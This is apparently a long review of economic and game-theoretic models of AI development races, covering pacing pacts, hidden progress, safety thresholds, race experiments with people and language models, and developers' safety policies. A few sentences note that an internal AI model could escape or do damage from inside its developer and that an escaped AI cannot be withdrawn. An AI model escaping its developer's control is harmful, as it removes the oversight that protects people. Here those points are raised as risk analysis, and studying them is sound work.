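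Firms might also track past behaviour and race forever if a rival breaks a pact. But Fudenberg and Koh find that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent joint pacing only when both firms already prefer such pacing to permanent racing. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome from a tie on the threshold.

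### A leader one year ahead

The paper's main example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both profiles are equilibria. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If one unit of time is ten years, firms discount the future at 30% a year, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and the effective hazard is 9% a year.

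The actual hazard in the example starts at zero and grows by about 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing. Racing is still an equilibrium, even though two firms that raced from the threshold would have a 33% chance of disaster within five years and an 80% chance within ten.

Now suppose that the leader is exactly on the threshold and the follower is one year behind. If the leader slows to half speed, it stays on the threshold and the follower draws level after two years. What the slowdown is worth depends on what happens next. For a lead of G units of time, its value per unit of the leader's initial profit is

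1/3 + (V − 1/3) × e^(−6G),

where V is 0.4 if both firms then pace and 0.3448 if both then race. Racing from the start is also worth 0.3448, or about 3.4 years of the leader's present profits.

The last column of the table below shows how likely the follower must be to join in pacing for the leader to do better by slowing down. The paper gives the results for a one-year lead over a follower that keeps racing, and the rest follow from the formula.

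| Lead | Slow down, then both pace | Slow down, then both race | Race from the start | Chance of joint pacing at which slowing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3827 | 0.3418 | 0.3448 | 7% |
| 1 year | 0.3699 | 0.3396 | 0.3448 | 17% |
| 2 years | 0.3534 | 0.3368 | 0.3448 | 48% |
| 3 years | 0.3444 | 0.3352 | 0.3448 | None is high enough |

With a one-year lead, slowing down leaves the leader 1.5% worse off if the follower keeps racing and about 7% better off if the follower slows down too. The leader therefore does better on average by slowing down if it thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the follower will do the same. But if the leader is certain that the follower will race, it will race too, and a follower that expects this has no reason to slow down.

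A longer lead makes this leader less willing to slow down. Until the follower catches up, the leader gives up growth without getting any restraint from the follower in return, and a longer lead means more years of this. If its lead exceeds about 2.9 years, the leader would rather race forever than pace and let the follower catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a longer lead always allows the leader to be more careful. This difference disappears if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, because a leader on the threshold then slows down however far ahead it is.

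Leads in AI are currently measured in weeks or months, which would put them in the favourable part of the table. In this respect, a close race may help a late push, because the leader has little to lose by letting the follower catch up and soon finds out whether the follower will cooperate.

### How the leader spends its lead

A leader above the threshold has to wait for safety to catch up, and the follower gets closer while it waits. Suppose safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and the leader is six months of progress above the threshold and two years ahead of its follower. The leader pauses for one year until safety catches up, which cuts its lead to one year. It then advances at half speed, keeping pace with safety, and the follower draws level after two more years.

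If the leader is instead a year of progress above the threshold and only one year ahead of the follower, its lead runs out before safety catches up. After one year the firms are level, but safety is still six months of progress behind, so both have to pause for another year before they can start pacing.

The leader can also gain by racing for a while before it pauses. In a second example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, g is 0.9 and the effective hazard is 0.2018, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. Safety is almost as fast as a racing firm, so each extra year of racing takes the leader only about five weeks of progress further from the threshold. Racing also raises the profits the leader will earn while it waits. The leader therefore races briefly and then pauses. The follower catches up before safety does, both firms pause until safety reaches them, and then they pace together. If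 the hazard above the threshold is constant, the leader's only options are to let the follower catch up at once or to race forever.

This looks like the schedule in the *AI 2040* roadmap, in which a company scales up quickly and then pauses when it gets close to dangerous systems. The motive is different, because the leader in the model races for profit and a stronger system does not help its safety research.

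Waiting too long can make pacing impossible. With the first example's numbers, joint pacing is an equilibrium, but level firms prefer to pause only while they are less than about six and a half years of progress above the threshold. Beyond that point, safety would take more than 13 years to catch up with them, and they would be in great danger for most of that time. They race on because pausing would mean giving up growth for a benefit they would probably not survive to see.

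### Hidden progress

All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed period before deployment. Rivals can't see the model, and it earns no profit and creates no danger, until the firm deploys it.

A firm that breaks a pact to pace can race unobserved until its rival detects the breach. If detection takes a year and a pacing firm advances at half the speed of a racing one, the cheating firm is six months ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can start racing too, but it cannot catch up, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer detection lag makes cheating more attractive.

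There may be a maximum lag beyond which joint pacing fails. At this lag, cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. To calculate it, keep the first example's values of α, β, r and g, but let the hazard be a constant h as soon as a firm is above the threshold. With a lag of L, cheating is worth

1/(1.5 + h) − e^(−(1.5 + h)L) × [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)],

and pacing is worth 0.4. If one unit of time is again ten years, the maximum lags are as follows.

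| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows joint pacing |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% a year | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

Anthropic's lag of about two months between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 would matter here only if the hazard was barely above 5%. But the lags in the model shrink as its other rates rise. If every rate were ten times as high, the maximum lag would fall from 10.5 months to about one month. When developers are close to the most dangerous systems and AI is speeding up research, a delay that was harmless a few years earlier could be enough to make a pact fail.

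The race model also leaves out what an AI model can do before its release. An internal model can speed up its developer's research, so a hidden lead may grow faster than the table allows for. The internal model could also escape or do damage from inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This would shorten the lag without forcing early releases.

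### Two firms and a safety threshold that nobody can move

With two firms, the leader has only one rival, and the race ends if that rival paces. A third firm that kept racing would eventually pass both and determine the hazard for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse this case, so their result applies most directly to a field in which two developers are well ahead of the rest.

Nobody in the model can speed up safety research. While the leader waits for the threshold to rise, the staff and computers it takes off capability work do nothing to help. The model therefore leaves out the main purpose of a late safety push and probably makes waiting look worse than it is. If safety in the first example advanced permanently at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the effective hazard would fall from 9% to 5.4% a year, but the upper cutoff would fall further, from 10% to 5%. The hazard would then be above the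 cutoff, so a leader on the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did.

More generally, faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing in the model. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but this matters less than its other effect, which is to let a pacing firm grow almost as fast as a racing one. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g is to one.

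The threshold is also the same for both firms, and both know where it is. If a leader kept its safety methods secret, it would raise only its own threshold, and a capability level that was safe for the leader could be dangerous for a follower. A follower that thinks the threshold is higher than the leader believes it to be will see no reason to pause yet.

The model also assumes that the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, which may make cooperation look harder than it is. Managers who also cared about deaths, including their own, would pace in some cases where these firms race. On the other hand, the model may make cooperation look easier than it is by assuming that neither firm can win outright. A leader that keeps racing stays ahead, because both firms have the same top speed, but its lead only raises its profits and never drives the rival out of the market.

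### When a desperate follower can still win

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race that either of two states can win. The states move through three levels of knowledge about a military technology, and in each period a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up. Such a state can use the technology at once or wait until it knows more. Using it may win the race, achieve nothing or cause a disaster for both states. A state can reduce the risk by using a weaker version than the best it could build, and at the third level it can win without any risk.

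Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, where e is again enmity. Suppose the follower's best system has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. If the follower is otherwise certain to lose, using the system gives it −0.11 − 0.7e and holding back gives it −e. It therefore uses the system if e is above about 0.37.

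If the follower catches up instead, it can build an equally strong system with more knowledge and much less risk, and it has a fair chance of winning later. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap when enmity is high and the follower is capable.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader who lets the follower catch up gives up profits in the hope of joint pacing. Here, letting the follower catch up may also stop it from gambling. But helping a follower that isn't yet capable enough to gamble could lead it to gamble, if the help doesn't let it catch up fully.

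In both models, what happens after a tie affects whether the leader should wait. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and a state's riskiest choice is to use the most powerful AI it can build. If that choice carries a disaster risk of between about 17% and 20%, the leader uses a weaker, safer version straight away. If the risk is above 20%, the leader can wait. The safer version is just as safe in both cases, but above 20% any state that catches up will also choose it, so the leader has less to fear from losing its lead.

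The same example shows how safety research can backfire. Both states always use the most powerful version they can build if its risk is below about 17%. Lowering that risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads both to use it, which raises the total chance of disaster. Further reductions do make the race safer. Faster safety progress has no such drawback in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the threshold marks a level of capability that is completely safe.

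Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude that it may sometimes be better to share safety results only once they reduce the risk substantially. A leading AI developer therefore has reason to be careful about sharing half-finished methods that would reassure a follower without making its system safe. This reason is weaker when enmity is high, because a follower that would deploy its most powerful system anyway is less dangerous with better safety methods.

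In the model's three-state version, having one leader and two followers is safest when enmity is low or the followers' systems are weak. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the followers' systems are strong. In intermediate cases, the safest arrangement can be two states tied for the lead and one behind.

A leader may be able to offer a follower access to some of its discoveries instead of a chance to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. In the model, such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because the follower would lose access to those discoveries if it broke the pact.

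## What one developer achieves by slowing alone

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader can gain by slowing down because its only rival may then slow down too. If there are three developers, a leader that slows down leaves the other two racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that, in its main example, one developer limiting itself reduces risk about a quarter as much as the same limit would if it bound all three.

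### Three developers, one prize and a shared risk

Gan models three equal developers through the takeoff period, in which AI systems go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. A fixed share goes to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Because of the research feedback loop, the same computing power achieves ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start.

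Every developer's work carries both state hazard and step hazard. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both from then on, and a year of it cuts later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. If there is none, each ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth 3B. A developer's payoff is

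chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (B + 3B × chance of winning the prize).

Finishing early helps a developer win but does not guarantee it. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time.

Two forces make these developers go faster than they would under a common rule, meaning one limit on research that binds them all. They compete for the prize, and each ignores the losses that its own speed may cause its rivals. Gan measures both forces by asking how much one more month of delay would have to lower the cumulative hazard (all the monthly hazards added together) before a racing developer accepted it. With N developers, the answer is

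N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, 0.25% is enough. Ignoring rivals' losses triples that to 0.75%, and the contest adds another 7.5 points. The contest drops out under a common rule because nobody's chance of winning changes when all three slow down together.

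### The race and the common rule

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the research share that maximizes the three developers' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. At a share of 0.06%, capability research has almost stopped, but the takeoff still ends within six years because computing power keeps growing.

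The 69 months and the 5.8% are the model's outputs for assumed inputs, not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gave them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that result.

Choosing κ this way also guarantees that the contest matters, because the contest has to account for whatever the other force and discounting cannot. How much it matters still depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if done first, but only 39% if done after removing the other force.

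Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then allows 0.72% of computing power for research and lowers the risk to 3.8%. By Gan's formula, the takeoff lasts about 48 months at that level. Removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second. Racing is still much faster than the common rule, but averaged over the two orders, the developers' disregard for one another's losses now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

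### When only one slows down

In the next calculation, one developer commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses. The prize column follows from Gan's contest formula, and the other columns are Gan's results.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Restrained developer's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common limit's benefit |
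|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained developer's own work becoming safer. If that developer posed no danger and its two rivals carried on at 50%, the rivals would still cause a catastrophe 60% of the time. Gan's 57% is lower only because the rivals slow down somewhat.

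The rivals slow down because the prize is large. With one competitor far behind, each remaining rival has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe, but an extra month of speed also changes its odds of winning more. When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3B with three developers and 8B with four. Gan uses a prize of exactly 3B, so with three developers a slight slowdown has no effect on the rivals.

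Under Gan's payoff formula, a developer that cuts its research share to 0.06% loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's more than doubles. If it cuts its share to 10% instead, it loses only about 2% and still lowers the risk by seven percentage points. A leader that cares even a little about the harm a catastrophe would do to others could reasonably accept that loss.

In the lower-risk case, if one developer followed the common rule and its rivals did not react, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5%. That reduction is 31% of the rule's benefit, so lower danger does not make acting alone much more effective in relative terms.

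These results assume that developers moving at the same speed contribute equally to the hazard. A leader much closer to dangerous capabilities than its rivals would achieve more by slowing down, and an unusually careful leader would achieve less. In Gan's companion paper on rival countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that only older models may do AI research both make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe, but they raise the risk for the world as a whole if the follower keeps racing.

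### Slowing down late

The developers in Gan's model keep the same research share throughout, so none of them can race first and slow down near the end. A constant share mostly slows the early stages, because growing computing power and better models make up for it later. By Gan's formulas, the common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff, about 49 of them in the first half of the capability scale. AI Futures Project criticises limits of this kind because it wants most of the extra time to come late.

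Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard lies in the second half of the scale, which takes only the last three months at full speed. The first 15 months then carry a 29% chance of catastrophe, and if none occurs, the last three carry a 65% chance. This seems to favour a late safety push, but Gan's assumption that safety research is equally productive throughout favours an early one, because knowledge gained early lowers the hazard for longer.

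The same hazard formulas allow a rough test. Suppose one developer stops capability research for four months, moves the freed computing power to safety, and then resumes its old path with the extra knowledge. The others keep racing at 50%. As in Gan's example of a pause, the calculation leaves out growth in computing power while the developer waits.

| One developer's four-month pause | Chance of catastrophe |
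|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start of the takeoff | 68% |
| Halfway up the capability scale | 71% |
| Halfway, with safety research three times as productive | 67% |
| Halfway, with rivals adopting the safety results when they reach that point | 59% |

The late pause is better than the early one if safety research is a little more than twice as productive by then. The *AI 2040* roadmap's estimate of how AI speeds up safety research implies that the research would be almost exactly twice as productive at the halfway point, so the two pauses are about equal on these assumptions. A pause after the halfway point could gain more from AI assistance, but there would be less danger left for it to reduce.

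Sharing the results matters more than the timing. A leader that pauses alone and keeps its safety methods secret protects everyone from only one of the three sources of danger. The 59% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the methods work equally well on rivals' systems and that rivals do not speed up in response. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive for everyone, racing developers speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the gain. Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of the race from 75% to 53.6%, while research rises from 50% to 75% of computing power. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4.1%.

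Another weakness is that if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50% research share. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each additional month of exposure is more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts with medians of nine to 18 months, so this problem affects a good part of the plausible range. If κ stays at 0.075, developers facing a nine- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into research, the model's maximum.

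The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although the questions were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff. At such low risks, developers would race at more than 50% even without a prize, and a leader would have little reason of its own to slow down.

### More developers, or no secrets

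In Gan's race model, adding developers makes the race faster. With two developers, each would put 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53%. With four, each would put in 95%, and the chance would be 81%. When there are more developers, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources. The total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

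If developers immediately shared every capability finding, there would be no race. They would all advance together, so none could improve its chance of winning by working faster. Each would contribute a third of the total research effort, and so cause a third of both the earlier finish and the extra danger. Each would therefore give the two the same relative weight as under a common rule, and the average research share would fall to the same 0.06%.

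This requires developers to publish everything immediately. Delaying publication by two months would improve a developer's odds against each rival by about 16%, and any research it kept private would give it a reason to race again. Foreign developers could also use the findings without publishing their own. Gan's hazard represents loss of control, so it excludes misuse of what developers publish. Current open-weight releases are far from full, immediate publication because the companies with the strongest models keep them closed.

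### Followers who wait and watch

A rival can also learn from what happens to the leader's product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release an AI system now or wait one period. An early release reveals whether the system is safe. A firm that waits can test its own system and watch its rival's, which may have the same fault. But the firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its system is safe.

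This invented example uses their formulas. There is a 60% chance that both systems share a dangerous fault. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe system, but loses 1 from an unsafe system and then withdraws it. If both firms release at the same time, they split gains and losses equally.

| First firm's later market share | Faults that tests catch | Each firm if both wait | Firm that releases alone | Firm that waits while its rival releases | Each firm if both release | What happens |
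|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | Both wait |
| 90% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both release |
| 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both wait, or both release |

In the top row, neither firm wants to go first, because each would earn more by watching the other take the risk. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, since the firms would earn more in total if one of them released early. But if a catastrophe would do enough harm and both periods count equally, social welfare is highest when both firms wait.

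In the bottom row, each firm would earn twice as much if both waited, but a firm that expects its rival to release will release too. A leader's promise to wait could lead both firms to wait if the follower believed it. In the middle row, a promise would not help, because the follower would earn more by releasing alone. In the model, premature releases also become more common as the firms' systems become more similar, at least when tests are perfect. If both systems are likely to be safe, the firms expect to compete later, and each has more to gain from entering first.

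Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This is plausible for many faulty products, but not for an AI that has escaped its developer's control. The firms in their model also choose only when to release a finished system, which does not necessarily affect how fast they build the next one.

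## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The race models discussed so far assume that developers work out and make their best choice. Researchers have also studied players who calculate less carefully. They first simulated developers that copy whatever has worked well, and later had people and language models play much the same game.

### Strategies that spread when they pay

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 AI developers that race one another in pairs. A race takes W rounds at normal speed. In each round, a developer can work safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. The two share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the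 time has a probability of p/2.

Some developers always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, which means they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers compare their earnings with those of others and tend to switch to strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

Suppose the prize is close and far larger than the benefit from any single round. Two unsafe developers win it s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Developers are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

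p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Counting one meeting with each type, the unsafe strategy wins one and a half prizes and the safe strategy wins half a prize. Safe play therefore spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

| Speed advantage of unsafe work | Everyone is better off safe if p is above | Safe play spreads if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
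| 50% | 33% | 78% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% |
| 200% | 67% | 89% |

Between the two thresholds, unsafe play takes over even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. The upper threshold never falls below two thirds, however small the speed advantage, because a developer that finishes even slightly earlier wins everything.

When the prize is far away, earnings from each round matter more, and unsafe play dominates only if the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are both low. A late safety push would come when the prize is close, which is less favourable to safe play. With more developers in each race, it is more likely that one of them plays unsafe and wins, and the range of risks in which safe play spreads by itself disappears.

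In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) model a race and find that unsafe play becomes much less common when some developers have many more rivals than others. It hardly changes when every developer has the same number of rivals, whether four or eight. The leading AI companies nearly all compete with one another, so they are probably closer to the case with equal numbers of rivals.

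In both models, a developer's strategy takes no account of who is ahead. They therefore cannot show whether a leader would ease off.

### The same race with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company, and could see each other's past moves and progress.

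A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both moves were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one player made an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

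Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows a player's expected earnings over an average race if neither player ever changes strategy.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
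|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching its rival, so mutual safety depends on each trusting the other. That trust is hard to justify because a player can make one unsafe move, play safe afterwards and win by half a step at little risk.

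From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions the researchers had made before collecting data: that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players were unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two groups.

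An evolutionary model that assumed players reliably copy more successful strategies predicted that almost everyone in the experiment would play unsafely at 10% and 60% risk, and almost no one would at 90%. People's choices varied far less with the risk. To fit those choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak. With their best-fitting value, a player had only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earned 50 units more.

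They responded more to each other. In a regression that also included race position, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied a player's odds of moving unsafely in the next round by 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the fullest version, the factor was 1.8 for a player who had just been safe. But the regression the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, gave a factor of only 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe anyway.

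If the copying is real, it supports the hope in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a follower may slow down once the leader does.

### What players in the lead did

The effect of being ahead depended on what had happened in the previous round. The next table shows how the odds of an unsafe move changed with each step of lead, calculated from the coefficients of the fullest regression.

| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
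|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both players had made safe moves, players who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe move. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

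A late safety push is harder because the leader has been racing and has to switch to pacing. The bottom two rows cover this case, and in them a longer lead went with slightly more unsafe play. When the regression uses a single effect for all four situations, a longer lead also goes with slightly more unsafe play, though the effect is not significant. The experiment therefore weakly supports the idea that a careful leader stays careful, but does not support the idea that a racing leader slows down because it is ahead.

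The figures are hard to interpret because players gained a lead by taking more risks than their rivals. Both players started level and only unsafe moves were faster, so a player one step ahead had made exactly two more unsafe moves than the rival. A habit of taking risks could therefore hide any tendency to play more safely when ahead. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would avoid this problem.

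Leaders also had good reason not to play safe. A player who is one step ahead at the start of the fifth round or later, and who plays safe from then on while the rival plays unsafe, has a 20% chance of winning, a 16% chance of a tie and a 64% chance of losing.

### How far the game resembles competition between firms

A setback in the game harms only the player who took the risks, and a follower faces one only if it catches up, so it has very little to lose from an unsafe move while it is behind. That could make even quite cautious players fear falling behind. In AI, a follower's catastrophe could also destroy the leader. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, sharing the setback leaves the thresholds unchanged when the prize is close, but this experiment did not test whether people would behave the same way under a shared risk.

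Timing doesn't affect safety in the game either. Risk depends on the share of unsafe moves over the whole race, so a safe move in the last round reduces it as much as one in the first. Players can't stop completely, because safe play still advances them at two thirds of full speed, and they learn nothing from going slowly. The game therefore lacks the main reasons for saving a slowdown until the end.

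Participants also had little at stake. They received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5, and they could not talk to their rival. An AI company risks billions, has to persuade a board and investors, and has watched its rivals for years. Larger stakes might make players more careful about a setback or more determined to win, and the experiment cannot show which. The finding most likely to carry over to AI companies is that players copy a rival's moves, because many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments have found it too, but the effect is unlikely to be the same size.

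### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. For five of them, the study reports how often they chose the unsafe move at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
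| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The other two, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the unsafe move in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Opus 5's behavior changed sharply with the level of risk: it chose the unsafe move almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

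GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the average doesn't show how differently people play. Pham and colleagues compared players' first five rounds and found eleven common patterns, although 13% of all players, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People used all eleven patterns, while every Opus 5 player followed one of just two, both of which began with a safe move by each side. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on the gap between the players.

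The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%. Larger models may well understand the game better, but a plausible series of moves is not enough to show that they do.

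### More than two players

Pham and colleagues tested only the two small OpenAI models in races of three to five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither AI model became steadily less safe as players were added, although the evolutionary model would suggest that they should. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe with three players than in the two-player game, but the payoffs and the prompt also changed, so the extra player may not be the reason.

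With no description of the executive in the prompt, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was first or tied for first, and 33% of the time when it was last. The 20% includes every opening move, because all the players start level, so the gap may not mean that leaders ease off. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, leaders were unsafe more often than players in last place (63% versus 50%). The probable cause, as in the human experiment, is that players who make more unsafe moves are more likely to end up in front. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

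### Strategy exercises

Strategy exercises are less controlled than experiments so that they can include governments, negotiation and surprise. One of the best known is Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. He and his colleagues also built an online version, but they find the board game more instructive.

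The organisers have drawn lessons from 43 games by systematically questioning three senior facilitators. This is a good way to collect recurring storylines, but the facilitators' memories are a poor basis for estimating how often a leading team slowed down or whether it then lost its lead.

Axios reports that teams in the storylines sometimes take military action when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The online experiment didn't allow this, because a follower could only speed up. If governments might attack a developer that gets too far ahead, a long lead is also a risk, and the leader would have to convince them that it was using the time for safety.

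## What developers have promised and what their pauses show

AI companies have published policies on how they will respond to danger, and some of their promises depend on what rivals do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons, so we can compare the promises with what the companies did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful project with compatible values gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower that keeps this promise has an enmity of zero, so the leader need not fear it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and the promise doesn't apply when OpenAI is in the lead.

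OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specifies the safeguards for each. The April 2025 version says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

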